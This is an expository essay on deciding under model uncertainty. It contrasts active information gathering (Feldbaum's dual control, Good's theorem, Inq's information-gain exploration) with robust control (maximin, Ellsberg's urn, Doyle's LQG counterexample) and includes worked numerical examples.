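# Gathering Information or Guarding Against Model Error: Two Approaches to Safe Decisions Under Uncertainty

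## Two ways to be safe when the model may be wrong

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a doctor, a firm, an autopilot or a computer program. It chooses using a model, a description of how the world will respond to its actions, and the model may be wrong. The agent can recover from most mistakes, but not from one that kills the patient or breaks up the aircraft. Researchers in decision theory, control theory and machine learning have developed two main ways to guard against unrecoverable mistakes. The agent can gather information before it commits itself, or it can choose actions whose results will be acceptable however the model is wrong.

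Safety in this setting means avoiding irreparable harm while still acting. An agent that refuses every action rarely causes harm, but it is useless. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of risks from AI systems that act on their own, defines safety as not causing harm and robustness as staying reliable when conditions are poor. It treats robustness as often necessary for safety but not sufficient. For example, a medical pump that holds its dose steady through every fault is robust, but it is dangerous if the dose is wrong.

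### Chance and ignorance

Hüllermeier and Waegeman's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates two kinds of uncertainty with two questions, each with "head" and "tail" as its possible answers. The first is how a tossed coin will land, and the second is what the Swahili word *kichwa* means. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word. Uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge, and that observation could reduce, is called epistemic. The coin's uncertainty is called aleatoric, because it comes from irreducible chance. A single forecast can involve both kinds. A forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% from so little data that the estimate itself is doubtful.

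Bayesians, who express all uncertainty as probabilities and update them on evidence, often reply that the distinction makes no difference to a decision, because a probability of one half should be treated the same way whatever its source. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that this may be right for an agent that has to choose immediately. But often an agent can refuse to choose, wait, or first do something solely to reduce the uncertainty, and much of the disagreement about safety is about what those extra options are worth.

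### Three depths of ignorance

An agent's model set is the collection of possible worlds, or possible descriptions of a system, that the agent considers. There are three levels of ignorance, depending on how the truth relates to that set.

In the mildest case, the agent knows the form of the model but not the values of some parameters, such as aerodynamic drag. Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, plan flights for a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. Their planner has the equations of motion and a bounded range that contains the unknown values. The model set is that range, so a flight plan that is safe for every value in the range is safe for the true one.

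With less knowledge, the agent does not know which model holds, but the right one is in its set, which can be enormous. Murray and Palladino (2018), in *A model for system uncertainty in reinforcement learning*, give their agent a probability distribution over a space of functions, each a possible law of motion, and assume that the true law is in that space. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, describe a family of models by an index, which may take values in a small set of labels, a continuous range or an infinite-dimensional space. Mathematically, an agent can treat an unknown index much as it treats an unknown number, such as a drag coefficient.

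At the greatest depth the truth lies outside the model set. This is misspecification. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) describes decision makers who have good reasons for the models they use and are afraid that none of them is correct. An index is no help to them, because the missing model has no entry. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), which studies agents who revise their causal models, explains why the case is awkward: an agent who knew which models she had left out would simply give them a little probability. The hard case is the agent who knows that something is missing and cannot say what. The paper gives each of her actions *a* a weight ξ(*a*) for the unforeseeable, sets a single value *v*\* on learning something unforeseeable, and scores the action as

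ξ(*a*) · *v*\* + (1 − ξ(*a*)) · (expected value under her present beliefs).

She tends to avoid actions with a large ξ if *v*\* is low and to favour them if it is high. Since *v*\* stands for outcomes she cannot describe, it looks more like an attitude than the result of a calculation.

*Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) makes the same distinction in more familiar terms. Known unknowns are the uncertain aspects of the world that a system can reason about explicitly, and unknown unknowns are the aspects its models do not capture. Unknown unknowns are a practical problem because an agent's confidence may stay high when its model is wrong. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) uses the term for cases where a predictive model is highly confident and wrong, such as images of white dogs given to a classifier whose training images did not represent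 them. A learner that asks for help only when its confidence is low will miss these cases.

Other authors divide the subject slightly differently. Statisticians call a problem *M*-closed when the true model is on the list of candidates, and *M*-open when they know that it is not and cannot write it down. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) takes these terms from an earlier textbook. Many economists distinguish risk, ambiguity and misspecification. By risk they mean chance within one given probability model, so an unknown number and an unknown model both fall under ambiguity. *Three Layers of Uncertainty* (Aydogan, Berger and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that measured attitudes to each of the three separately, in three pools of subjects, and found that people do treat them differently. The experiment does not settle how a careful agent ought to treat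 them.

### Passive and active learning

An agent learns actively if it changes what it does to get data it would not otherwise have had, and passively if it pursues its goal and learns from whatever data come along. Murray and Palladino's agent learns passively. At each moment it picks the plan with the lowest expected cost under its present beliefs, moves, observes the law of motion in a small neighbourhood of its position, and plans again.

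Passive learning can fail completely, however long it goes on. Young (2026) proves this with a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. A hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. All the training data come from location 0, where each label is a fair coin flip independent of the bit. At location 1, the label equals the bit. An agent that has to predict the label at location 1 learns nothing about it from even a million observations at location 0, but a single observation at location 1 reveals the bit.

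The contrast remains when the labels are noisy. If the label at location 1 is wrong 10% of the time, one look no longer removes all the uncertainty, but each further look multiplies Young's upper bound on the remaining uncertainty by 2√(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6. Observations at location 0 still contribute nothing. If a small share η of the ordinary data comes from location 1, passive learning eventually works, but the agent needs on the order of 1/η observations before it gains much.

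So "reducible" always means reducible by a particular way of collecting data. This is a problem for safety because the data an agent collects in familiar, harmless places may carry no information about dangerous ones. This favours active learning, but with a large reservation. Looking at location 1 in Young's example harms nobody, so the example doesn't address the risk of exploring dangerous places.

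Active learning is also limited, because it removes ignorance but not chance. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes learning as reducing ambiguity to ordinary risk. For example, an agent that learns what each marble in a box is worth still does not know which one it will draw.

### A test problem

A small example shows how the two approaches differ. An agent finds an unfamiliar device. Using it gives a reward of +10 if it is benign and −100 if it is harmful, and leaving it alone gives 0. The agent estimates a 5% chance that the device is harmful. It can also first run a harmless, perfectly accurate test, which reduces its reward by 1, and then use the device only if it is benign.

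| Act | Benign (95%) | Harmful (5%) | Expected value | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use it untested | +10 | −100 | 4.5 | −100 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test first | +9 | −1 | 8.5 | −1 |

An agent that maximises expected value runs the test, because the price is 1 and the value of information is 5. The value of information is how much better the agent expects to do by observing before it chooses. Its best choice without a test is worth 4.5, and a free test would raise that to 9.5 by removing the 5% chance of losing 100.

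An agent that follows the worst-case rule, or maximin, chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcomes here are −100 for using the device, 0 for leaving it alone and −1 for testing it first, so the agent leaves it alone. In the worst case for testing, the test finds harm and the agent leaves the device alone anyway, having lost 1. The 5% chance of harm doesn't affect the choice. The agent would still refuse the test if testing lost it only 0.01, or if the chance of harm were one in a million, as long as its model set included a harmful device.

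The statistician L. J. Savage described an early version of this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth of unknown quality. He can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Using the saucer tells him whether the egg is good but leaves him a saucer to wash. Gaifman and Liu (2015) observe in *Context-Dependent Utilities* that a cook will skip the saucer if he is confident enough that the egg is good and dislikes washing up enough. A cook who judges each option only by its worst outcome will throw the egg away if he minds wasting a good egg less than washing a saucer.

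Decision theorists take the worst-case rule seriously largely because of a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, which Formenti (2026) retells in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black supports both choices, because the first implies that it is below one third and the second implies that it is above one third. A bettor who judges each bet by the least favourable mixture of balls makes both choices, and Formenti defends them as reasonable when the stakes are high.

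The two rules are special cases of a more general one. An expected-utility agent scores an act *f* by ∫*u*(*f*)d*p*, its average utility under one probability distribution *p*. A more cautious agent considers a set *C* of distributions and scores the act by its lowest average utility across them, min<sub>*p*∈*C*</sub> ∫*u*(*f*)d*p*. If *C* contains only the 5% estimate, the agent tests the device. If *C* contains every chance of harm from 0 to 100%, the lowest average for each act is the utility of its worst outcome, so the agent walks away.

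Both agents avoid the −100, so they do equally well on harm alone. But the agent that walks away gives up an expected 8.5, and safety as defined above includes getting something done, so testing looks like the better policy here.

The choice to test is also fairly insensitive to the 5% estimate. If *p* is the chance of harm, using the device untested is worth 10 − 110*p* and testing first is worth 9 − 10*p*, so testing is the best choice for any *p* between 1% and 90%. But an agent that mistakenly puts the chance of harm at 0.5% will skip the test, expecting 9.45 without it and 8.95 with it. If the true chance is 30%, that choice loses 23 on average. The expected-value agent tests only because it is uncertain about the device, so an overconfident model can remove this protection. A good average is also little comfort when the −100 stands for something irreparable. An agent that used twenty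 such devices untested, each with an independent 5% chance of harm, would have about a 64% chance of using at least one harmful device, and the gains from the others would not undo the damage.

The example also favours testing because the test takes few resources, never errs and cannot itself set off the harm, and because the device can only be "benign" or "harmful". Real agents seldom have all of these advantages. Some tests require switching the device on, which could set off the harm, and some devices do something that nobody listed as a possibility.

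### Three positions

There are three positions on what an agent should mainly rely on when its model may be wrong and some errors are final. The first is that it should gather information, taking actions partly to learn from the results, as engineers do in dual control. The second is that it should follow one policy that works for every system in its model set, which is the aim of robust control. The third is that it should be cautious and ask for help, judging actions by their worst case and turning to a mentor (a person or trusted policy that can act in its place) when no action looks acceptable.

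An agent can combine the two approaches. The quadrotor planner of Naveed and colleagues first computes a backup path that is safe for every parameter value in its range. It then looks for detours that would narrow the range, and takes one only if it can verify that the detour is also safe and fits the mission's budget, so it learns only within the limits set by robustness. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (2025), which presents an AI planner, emphasizes learning and claims that robust decisions require explicitly planned information-seeking actions. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) assumes the worst among the world-models it still finds plausible, and defers to its mentor when every action looks worthless on that assumption. The three systems differ in whether the agent avoids irreparable harm mainly by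 finding out in time, by following a policy that would have been acceptable anyway, or by having somebody else step in.

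## The case for gathering information

People who favour gathering information treat an agent's ignorance as part of its situation, like the amount of fuel it has left. A pilot who doesn't know whether the runway is clear flies over it before landing, just as a pilot who is short of fuel makes a detour to refuel. Both manoeuvres delay the arrival but improve what the pilot can do next. On this view, an agent doesn't need a separate preference for learning. If it works out all the consequences of an action, including what it will know afterwards, it will gather information whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

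### Feldbaum's dual control

The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum turned this idea into mathematics in papers published in 1960 and 1961. Rantzer, in *Dual Control Revisited*, describes Feldbaum's principle as control that is "probing as well as directing", and gives the example of an antenna that must point at a target. The antenna's controller measures only signal strength, which shows how far off target the antenna is but not on which side. To find out, the controller has to move the antenna, which may weaken the signal. In dual control, the controller chooses each action both for its direct effect and for the information it provides.

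Control theorists describe a system by its state, the quantities (such as position and speed) that determine how it will respond. Feldbaum enlarged the state to include the controller's beliefs. Suppose that a system's output is *y* = *bu* + *e*, where *u* is the input, *e* is random noise with variance σ², and *b* is the gain, the strength of the output's response to the input. The controller doesn't know *b*. If its beliefs about *b* follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a mean *m* and a variance *P* describe them completely. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, give the rules for updating such beliefs. For a single unknown gain they reduce to

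new *m* = *m* + [*Pu* / (σ² + *Pu*²)] · (*y* − *mu*)

new *P* = *P*σ² / (σ² + *Pu*²).

Because the second rule doesn't contain *y*, the controller can calculate beforehand how much an input will narrow its uncertainty, although not which way its estimate will move. A large input gives a lot of information about the gain, but an input of 0 gives none because the output is then pure noise.

To choose between inputs, Feldbaum used dynamic programming, Richard Bellman's method of solving a problem backwards from its last period. Let *I* stand for the enlarged state, and let *V*<sub>*k*</sub>(*I*) be the lowest expected cost from period *k* to the end. The Bellman equation is

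*V*<sub>*k*</sub>(*I*) = min<sub>*u*</sub> E[ *c*(*x*, *u*) + *V*<sub>*k*+1</sub>(*I*′) | *I*, *u* ],

where *c*(*x*, *u*) is the immediate cost of using input *u* in physical state *x*, and *I*′ is the enlarged state after the next observation. In the last period there is no later decision to inform, so the controller simply minimises its expected cost under its present beliefs. One period earlier it does the same sum with the last period's answer added on, and so on back to the start.

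The term *V*<sub>*k*+1</sub>(*I*′) assigns a value to each observation. If one input leads to sharper beliefs than another, and those beliefs lower the expected later cost by 3, the controller will accept up to 3 more in immediate cost to use that input. This is the value of information from the device example, extended to any number of steps and to observations that are by-products of acting.

The equation is easy to write down but rarely possible to solve, because solving it requires *V* for every belief the controller might reach. Even with a single unknown gain, Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson computed their numerical solution on a grid of 9,801 beliefs, tried 401 inputs at each, and replaced the bell-shaped noise with simpler two-valued noise. They found that the optimal input departs from certainty equivalence (acting as if the best current estimate were the truth) where the estimated gain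 is small and its variance is large. With six unknown parameters, each belief consists of 6 means and 21 variances and covariances, so a grid with 100 values for each of these would have 10<sup>54</sup> points.

Some small cases have been solved numerically. Rantzer's *Dual Control* describes a 1986 solution by Åström and Helmersson for a gain that drifts at random. Their optimal controller explores when the gain is changing sign, which is when the right direction to push is most uncertain. Explicit formulas are rarer. Rantzer's *Minimax optimal dual control* (2026) derives one for systems with a single input, but for a different problem, in which an opponent picks the disturbances and the unknown parameters. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) notes that the optimum for the general problem is still out of reach and offers a substitute that rewards the controller directly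 for exploring.

### Caution and probing

Engineers can seldom compute the optimum, so they have tried to learn what it looks like and imitate it. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, approximated the later cost *V*<sub>*k*+1</sub> by planning a path as if the current estimates were right, then adding corrections for how the real path could deviate from it. This approximation splits the expected cost of an input into three terms.

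The certainty-equivalent term is the cost of the planned path itself. The caution term covers uncertainty that the present input cannot reduce but can make more or less expensive. A strong push through a gain that the controller knows badly, for example, leaves it very unsure where the system will end up. Bar-Shalom and Tse's probing term has the form

½ ∑<sub>*j*</sub> tr(*A*<sub>*j*</sub>*C*<sub>*j*</sub>).

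Here *C*<sub>*j*</sub> is the covariance matrix of the uncertainty that the controller expects to remain at a later period *j*, *A*<sub>*j*</sub> is the cost that this uncertainty will add, and "tr" adds up the diagonal entries of the product. A more informative input shrinks *C*<sub>*j*</sub>, and *A*<sub>*j*</sub> measures approximately how much that reduces the cost. The controller usually needs a smaller input to be cautious and a larger one to probe.

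The unknown gain shows the two pulling against each other. Suppose that the target for the output is 1, the gain *b* has mean 1 and variance 0.25, the noise variance is also 0.25, and the loss in each period is the squared distance from the target. The expected loss in one period is

(*u* − 1)² + 0.25*u*² + 0.25.

A certainty-equivalent controller minimises only the first term and sets *u* = 1. A cautious controller minimises the sum of the first term and the second, which comes from not knowing the gain, and sets *u* = 1/1.25 = 0.8. The third term is the noise, which no input can change.

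Now let ten later periods use what the first one teaches. By the updating rule, an input of *u* reduces the variance of the gain from 0.25 to 0.25/(1 + *u*²). If the estimate of the gain is still 1 and its variance is *P*, the best a cautious controller can do in a later period is an expected loss of *P*/(1 + *P*), plus noise. Putting the new variance into that expression gives 0.25/(1.25 + *u*²) for each later period. Leaving out the noise, the total to minimise is

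(*u* − 1)² + 0.25*u*² + 2.5/(1.25 + *u*²),

and the best first input is about 1.15.

| First input | Loss in first period | Loss in ten later periods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (caution alone) | 0.20 | 1.32 | 1.52 |
| 1 (certainty equivalence) | 0.25 | 1.11 | 1.36 |
| 1.15 (with probing) | 0.35 | 0.97 | 1.32 |

This is an approximation because it holds the estimate of the gain at 1 after the first period and assumes the controller learns nothing further. In fact, the first output will almost certainly change the estimate, and the controller would keep learning from later outputs.

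The best first input depends heavily on how long the controller will use what it learns. On the same approximation, it is about 0.84 with one later period, 1.0 with five and 2.1 with a hundred. With five, caution and probing happen to cancel, so a controller that ignored both would still choose the best input. Even with ten, certainty equivalence comes within 3% of the best total, while caution alone does noticeably worse.

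Bar-Shalom and Tse's own simulations gave weaker support for probing. They simulated seven cases of a system with an unknown gain and two control periods, averaging the loss over 10,000 runs for each first input. In six cases, a cautious controller that made no allowance for future observations came within 5% of the lowest average loss they could find, and in five of those it came within 1%. Their own controller, which took future learning into account, did slightly worse than the cautious one in all six.

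In the remaining case the estimated gain was 0, so even the direction of an input's effect was unknown. The cautious and certainty-equivalent controllers calculated that an input would do no good on average, so they applied none and got no information about the gain. Their average cost was 24.1. Bar-Shalom and Tse's controller applied an input of 2.4 to test the system's response, which lowered the average cost to 18.7. The best input they found, 1.67, gave 17.6.

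They attributed the weak results in the other cases to the short horizon and to what they called accidental learning, in which a controller that has to push the system anyway learns about the gain without deliberate probing. So probing seems to matter most where passive learning fails, as it did in Young's example of the hidden bit.

### Good's theorem

Feldbaum's controller performs worse now to gain information. When information requires no such sacrifice, a simpler and more general result applies, which the statistician I. J. Good published in a three-page note in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the problem behind it to several earlier philosophers, including A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Good answered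 that the better-informed bettor can expect to do at least as well. Frank Ramsey had proved a version in the 1920s without publishing it, and Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

The theorem concerns an agent who can either choose an act now or first make a free observation and then choose from the same acts. By the theorem, observing first has at least as high an expected utility as choosing now, and strictly higher unless a single act would be best whatever the agent observed.

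For the proof, let the hypotheses be *H*<sub>*i*</sub>, the acts *A*<sub>*j*</sub> and the possible results of the observation *E*<sub>*k*</sub>, and let *u*<sub>*ij*</sub> be the utility of act *A*<sub>*j*</sub> if *H*<sub>*i*</sub> is true. Define

*f*(*j*, *k*) = ∑<sub>*i*</sub> P(*H*<sub>*i*</sub>) P(*E*<sub>*k*</sub> | *H*<sub>*i*</sub>) *u*<sub>*ij*</sub>.

This is the part of act *j*'s expected utility that comes from cases in which the result is *k*. An agent who chooses now must take one act for all the results, so her highest possible expected utility is max<sub>*j*</sub> ∑<sub>*k*</sub> *f*(*j*, *k*). An agent who looks first can pick a different act for each result. By Bayes' theorem, the act that looks best to her after seeing *E*<sub>*k*</sub> is the one with the largest *f*(*j*, *k*), so her expected utility is ∑<sub>*k*</sub> max<sub>*j*</sub> *f*(*j*, *k*). Let *j*\* be the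 act that the first agent would choose. For every *k*, the largest *f*(*j*, *k*) is at least *f*(*j*\*, *k*), since an agent who looks can always ignore what she sees and choose *j*\* anyway. Adding these inequalities over *k* proves the theorem.

The free test that raised the expected value in the device example from 4.5 to 9.5 was perfect, but the theorem also covers unreliable tests. If the test is wrong 10% of the time, the cases that pass contribute 8.05 to the expected value of using the device, and the cases that fail contribute −3.55. Testing first and using the device only if it passes is therefore worth 8.05, which is 3.55 more than using it without testing. It also reduces the chance of using a harmful device from 5% to 0.5%.

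In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms sets out the proof's assumptions. The proof uses Savage's decision theory, in which the agent's choice of act is no evidence about which state of the world is true. The observation must not change the world or the available acts. Skyrms's example of a violation comes from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. The agent must also be certain that she will update her beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose the act that is best according to her new beliefs. Someone who expects to be brainwashed, or who knows that he throws his winnings away, may have good reason not to look. Finally, the observation must take no time, effort or money.

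Skyrms shows that the agent need not learn any definite proposition, as long as her present probability for each hypothesis equals the average of the probabilities she expects to have later. Other assumptions matter more. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, denies that the result is true in general, and *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that it fails for agents whose beliefs are not precise probabilities.

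For safety, the most serious problem is probably that a test may cause the harm it was meant to detect. A test that requires switching the device on carries this risk, and some such tests are fatal, so it is not an observation in Good's sense. The theorem also concerns what the agent expects before looking, so the unreliable test will still sometimes pass a harmful device that a timid agent would have left alone.

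### Exploring by expected information gain

Good's theorem gives no help in choosing between observations that all have a price, and Feldbaum's equation is usually too hard to solve. Many designers therefore replace the value of information with a quantity that is easier to compute, the expected information gain. It measures how far an observation is likely to move the agent's beliefs. If the agent gives each possible world ν the probability *w*(ν) before an observation and *w*′(ν) after it, the gain is

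∑<sub>ν</sub> *w*′(ν) log [*w*′(ν) / *w*(ν)].

Statisticians call this sum the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the observation changes nothing, and with logarithms to base 2 its unit is the bit. The expected gain is the average over the results the agent might see, weighted by their probabilities. For a perfect test of the device, the result "benign" gives only 0.07 bits, because the agent already thought it likely, and "harmful" gives 4.32 bits, so the expected gain is about 0.29 bits.

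An observation can have high information gain but no value to the agent. Finding out whether the device's serial number is odd or even would yield a full bit, more than three times as much as the safety test, but would normally be useless. Information gain also leaves out the effort and risk of making the observation. Its advantage is that the agent doesn't need to know what decisions it will face later. An agent that has learned everything it can about its world will have learned whatever turns out to matter.

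*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduces Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), an agent built on this measure. A reinforcement learner acts, receives observations and numerical rewards, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. Inq's model set contains every environment that a computer program could simulate, including random ones. Its prior, the probability it initially assigns to each environment, is higher for environments with shorter programs but never zero.

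Most of the time, Inq takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. Sometimes it follows an "expedition", a plan for the next *m* steps that has the highest expected information gain of all plans of that length. At each step, the probability that Inq follows a given *m*-step expedition is proportional to the expedition's expected information gain, up to a cap of 1/[*m*²(*m* + 1)]. Inq therefore explores less as it has less to learn, and the cap makes long expeditions rare and keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. Inq decides again at every step whether to continue, because an agent that locked itself into long expeditions would repeatedly go through long periods of low reward.

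Cohen and colleagues proved that the expected future reward of Inq's policy approaches that of the best possible policy, with probability 1, in every environment in the class. In outline, Inq's prior contains only a finite amount of uncertainty, so Inq has a finite amount to learn and its probability of exploring shrinks to zero. But Inq always has some chance of completing any expedition that it still expects to be informative. The probability of exploring can therefore shrink to zero only if even the most informative plans would yield little new information, and by then Inq can predict the results of any course of action well enough to choose the best. Inq's exploration has to be random because, as earlier work had shown, no deterministic policy can achieve this result in all such environments. An agent that explores at random, with probability 1/*t* at step *t*, can explore less and less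 often without ever stopping.

The proof assumes that the true environment is in the class and has a nonzero prior probability, and that Inq doesn't plan further and further ahead over time. The ideal Inq cannot run on any computer, so Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version in small grid worlds, where the agent had to find a cell that gave a reward 75% of the time. It did about as well as two rival methods on a 10 × 10 grid. On a 20 × 20 grid it matched one and beat the other, Thompson sampling. A Thompson sampling agent picks a possible world at random according to its beliefs and acts as if that world were real. When the reward in that world was out of planning range, the agent wandered aimlessly, while Inq kept heading for cells it had not seen.

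The theorem is weak as a safety result because it compares Inq with the best policy available from whatever situation Inq has reached. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that destroys itself on the first step would also satisfy the theorem.

### How much exploration is optimal

An agent that explores by information gain keeps learning as long as there is something left to learn, whereas a dual controller learns only if it expects this to improve its performance, so it may stop while still quite ignorant. *Revisiting Dynamic Programming for Exploration* (Wang, Colin and colleagues, 2025) presents a problem small enough to show exactly where the two approaches differ.

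They consider a system with an unknown parameter θ, for which the best input is −θ. Each input *u* produces the output θ*u* plus noise with variance 1. The controller has two periods and starts with an estimate *m* of θ and a variance *P*. In the second period it has no further use for information, so it applies −*m*, using its latest estimate. Working back to the first period, and dropping terms that the input cannot affect, they find that the best first input minimises

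(*u*² + 2*mu*) + *P*/(1 + *Pu*²).

The bracketed part is lowest at *u* = −*m*, the certainty-equivalent input. The last part is the variance remaining after the first observation, and it falls as the input's magnitude grows. So the exact solution separates into exploitation and exploration, much as Bar-Shalom and Tse's approximation did.

In this formula, the amount of exploration depends on the estimate and its variance. With an estimate of 0.1 and a variance of 2, certainty equivalence gives an input of −0.1, which would give the controller almost no information. The optimal input is about −0.76. With an estimate of 5 and the same variance, certainty equivalence gives −5 and the optimum is about −5.01, because an input that large is already informative. If the estimate is exactly 0, the controller explores only if the variance is above 1. Below that, the optimal input is 0 because the information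 gained wouldn't justify disturbing the system.

For longer horizons, Wang and colleagues apply the two-period solution repeatedly, each time as if only two periods were left. In ten-period simulations, they compared this method with five standard ones. Some of those add random noise to the input, and others favour options that might turn out well. Their method did well, but they caution that no approximation will always perform best.

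The timing of exploration also matters. In *A Study of Regret Minimization for Static Scalar Nonlinear Systems*, Wang considers a related problem in which the designer plans in advance how much random exploration to add in each period. The aim is to minimize expected regret, the shortfall against a controller that knew the parameter all along. Under the study's assumptions, the best plan is always either to never explore, because ordinary operation supplies enough data, or to do all the exploring in the first period, because a better model improves control in every period that follows.

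Exploring in the first period raises a safety concern, because that is when the controller knows least about what its experiments might do. In these studies, a bad input does harm for only one period. Early exploration is much harder to recommend where a single experiment could be fatal.

### Trusting the prior

All of these calculations average over the agent's prior, so an agent with a misleading prior will misjudge the value of information. Rantzer lists poor robustness to structural assumptions as one of two severe limitations of the probabilistic approach to dual control, the other being the amount of computation it requires.

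The unknown gain shows how this can happen even when the prior doesn't rule out the truth. Suppose the controller still estimates the gain at 1 but gives the estimate a variance of 0.01 instead of 0.25. Its best first input is then about 0.99, even when ten later periods could benefit from what it learns, so it hardly probes. Now let the true gain be −0.5, so that inputs push the output the wrong way. Ignoring noise, an input of 1 produces an output of −0.5 where the controller predicted 1. With the larger variance, the controller would cut its estimate from 1 to 0.25 after that observation and to 0 after a second. The overconfident controller cuts its estimate only to 0.94. At inputs of about 1, it would need some fifty such observations to reach 0, and it would miss the target badly each time.

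A Bayesian will reply that the fault lies in the prior, not the method. A variance of 0.01 means near-certainty that the gain lies between 0.7 and 1.3. A designer who isn't that sure should use a broad prior, which gives some real probability to every possibility the designer can't exclude. A broad prior need not lead to reckless inputs, because it increases caution as well as probing. With a variance of 1 in the same example, caution alone would halve the first input to 0.5, and including the value of learning would raise it to about 1.03.

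Inq's prior takes this remedy about as far as it can go. It gives every computable environment some probability, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any prior that gives the true environment more than zero. But an environment whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long starts with a probability of roughly 2<sup>−1000</sup>, so Inq may need something like 1,000 bits of evidence before it gives that environment much weight. Until then, it acts on simpler theories that may be wrong. The theorem also offers no guarantee if the prior, however broad, leaves out the true environment.

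Bayesians accept that someone has to choose the prior and may choose badly. They can fairly add that a designer who prefers a robust controller has to choose a model set, and that the controller protects only against the systems the designer thought to include.

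## The case for robustness

Supporters of robust control accept that learning helps, but they object to relying on it for safety. An aircraft has to stay in the air during its first second of flight, when its controller has learned nothing about that particular aircraft, so they want a guarantee that holds from the first action. They also want it to cover every model the designer can't rule out, however improbable it seems. Such a guarantee doesn't depend on a prior over those models, so a misleading prior can't undermine it.

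### Doyle's counterexample

This attitude owes much to a two-page note that the American engineer John Doyle published in 1978 about linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. LQG is a method for controlling a linear system with bell-shaped noise. It minimizes the average of a cost that grows with the square of the errors and of the control effort. An LQG controller has two parts. A filter combines the model with noisy measurements to estimate the state, and a feedback rule then sets the input as if the estimate were exact. As Tu (2017) explains, an engineer can design the two parts separately and the combination is still optimal. Bernhardsson and Åström mention in *Control System Design* that LQG has been used in the space program and in aircraft design.

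If the controller can measure the whole state exactly, it needs no filter, and the optimal design tolerates large errors in the model. According to Bernhardsson and Åström, the system stays stable at any actuator strength from half the modelled value upwards, a range called the gain margin. Doyle's *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (1978) showed that the full method, which uses a filter to estimate the state, has no guaranteed margin.

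Doyle's example has two changing quantities, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and the controller measures only the first:

rate of change of *x*<sub>1</sub> = *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + *w*

rate of change of *x*<sub>2</sub> = *x*<sub>2</sub> + *mu* + *w*

measurement = *x*<sub>1</sub> + *v*.

The input is *u*, *w* is a random disturbance with variance σ², and *v* is measurement noise with variance 1. Without control, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> grow without bound. The controller minimises the average of *q*(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>)² + *u*², so a large *q* means accuracy matters much more than effort. The strength of the actuator is *m*, which the controller's model assumes is 1. Everything else in the model is correct.

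In Tu's derivation, the filter corrects its estimate with a gain of *d* = 2 + √(4 + σ²), and the feedback rule responds to the estimate with a gain of *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*). The system can be stable only if

*d* + *f* − 4 + 2(*m* − 1)*df* > 0 and 1 + (1 − *m*)*df* > 0.

The first condition fails if the actuator is too weak, and the second if it is too strong. Both hold only if *m* lies between 1 − (*d* + *f* − 4)/(2*df*) and 1 + 1/(*df*). This interval shrinks towards 1 as the gains grow. With both gains at 10,000, Tu finds that the system is unstable at *m* = 1.000001, an error of one part in a million. If the controller could measure both quantities, the same feedback rule would keep the system stable for any *m* from 0.0004 upwards.

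Smaller gains help only a little. Neither gain can fall below 4, and at that limit the controller still fails if the actuator is 6.25% stronger or 12.5% weaker than the model. The margin is smallest when *q* is large or when the designer assumes a large disturbance. Doyle observed that engineers had often treated both as ways of making a design less sensitive.

The example proves that LQG control has no general guarantee of robustness, not that most LQG controllers are fragile. Doyle concluded that designers had to test the margins of each design. A Bayesian can also object that the fault lies in giving *m* = 1 a probability of 1, as if the actuator were known exactly, and not in averaging over possibilities. That seems right, but a designer who treats *m* as unknown will still have to treat something else as known to keep the calculation manageable. In Doyle's example, an error too small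 for most instruments to detect is enough to cause failure.

### Bounding the model's error

Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990), in *Feedback Control Theory*, start from the premise that no mathematical model matches a physical system exactly, so they model the system as a set. They take a nominal system *P*, the designer's best single model, and allow for every system of the form

(1 + Δ*W*<sub>e</sub>)*P*.

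A linear system responds to a sine wave with another wave of the same frequency, which may be larger or smaller and may lag behind. *P* describes this response at each frequency. *W*<sub>e</sub> is the largest relative error the designer allows for, such as 0.1 at frequencies where the model is accurate to within 10%. It usually grows with frequency, because fast vibrations are hard to model. Δ stands for what the designer doesn't know. It can be any stable system that never makes a wave larger, so the set includes systems far more complicated than *P*.

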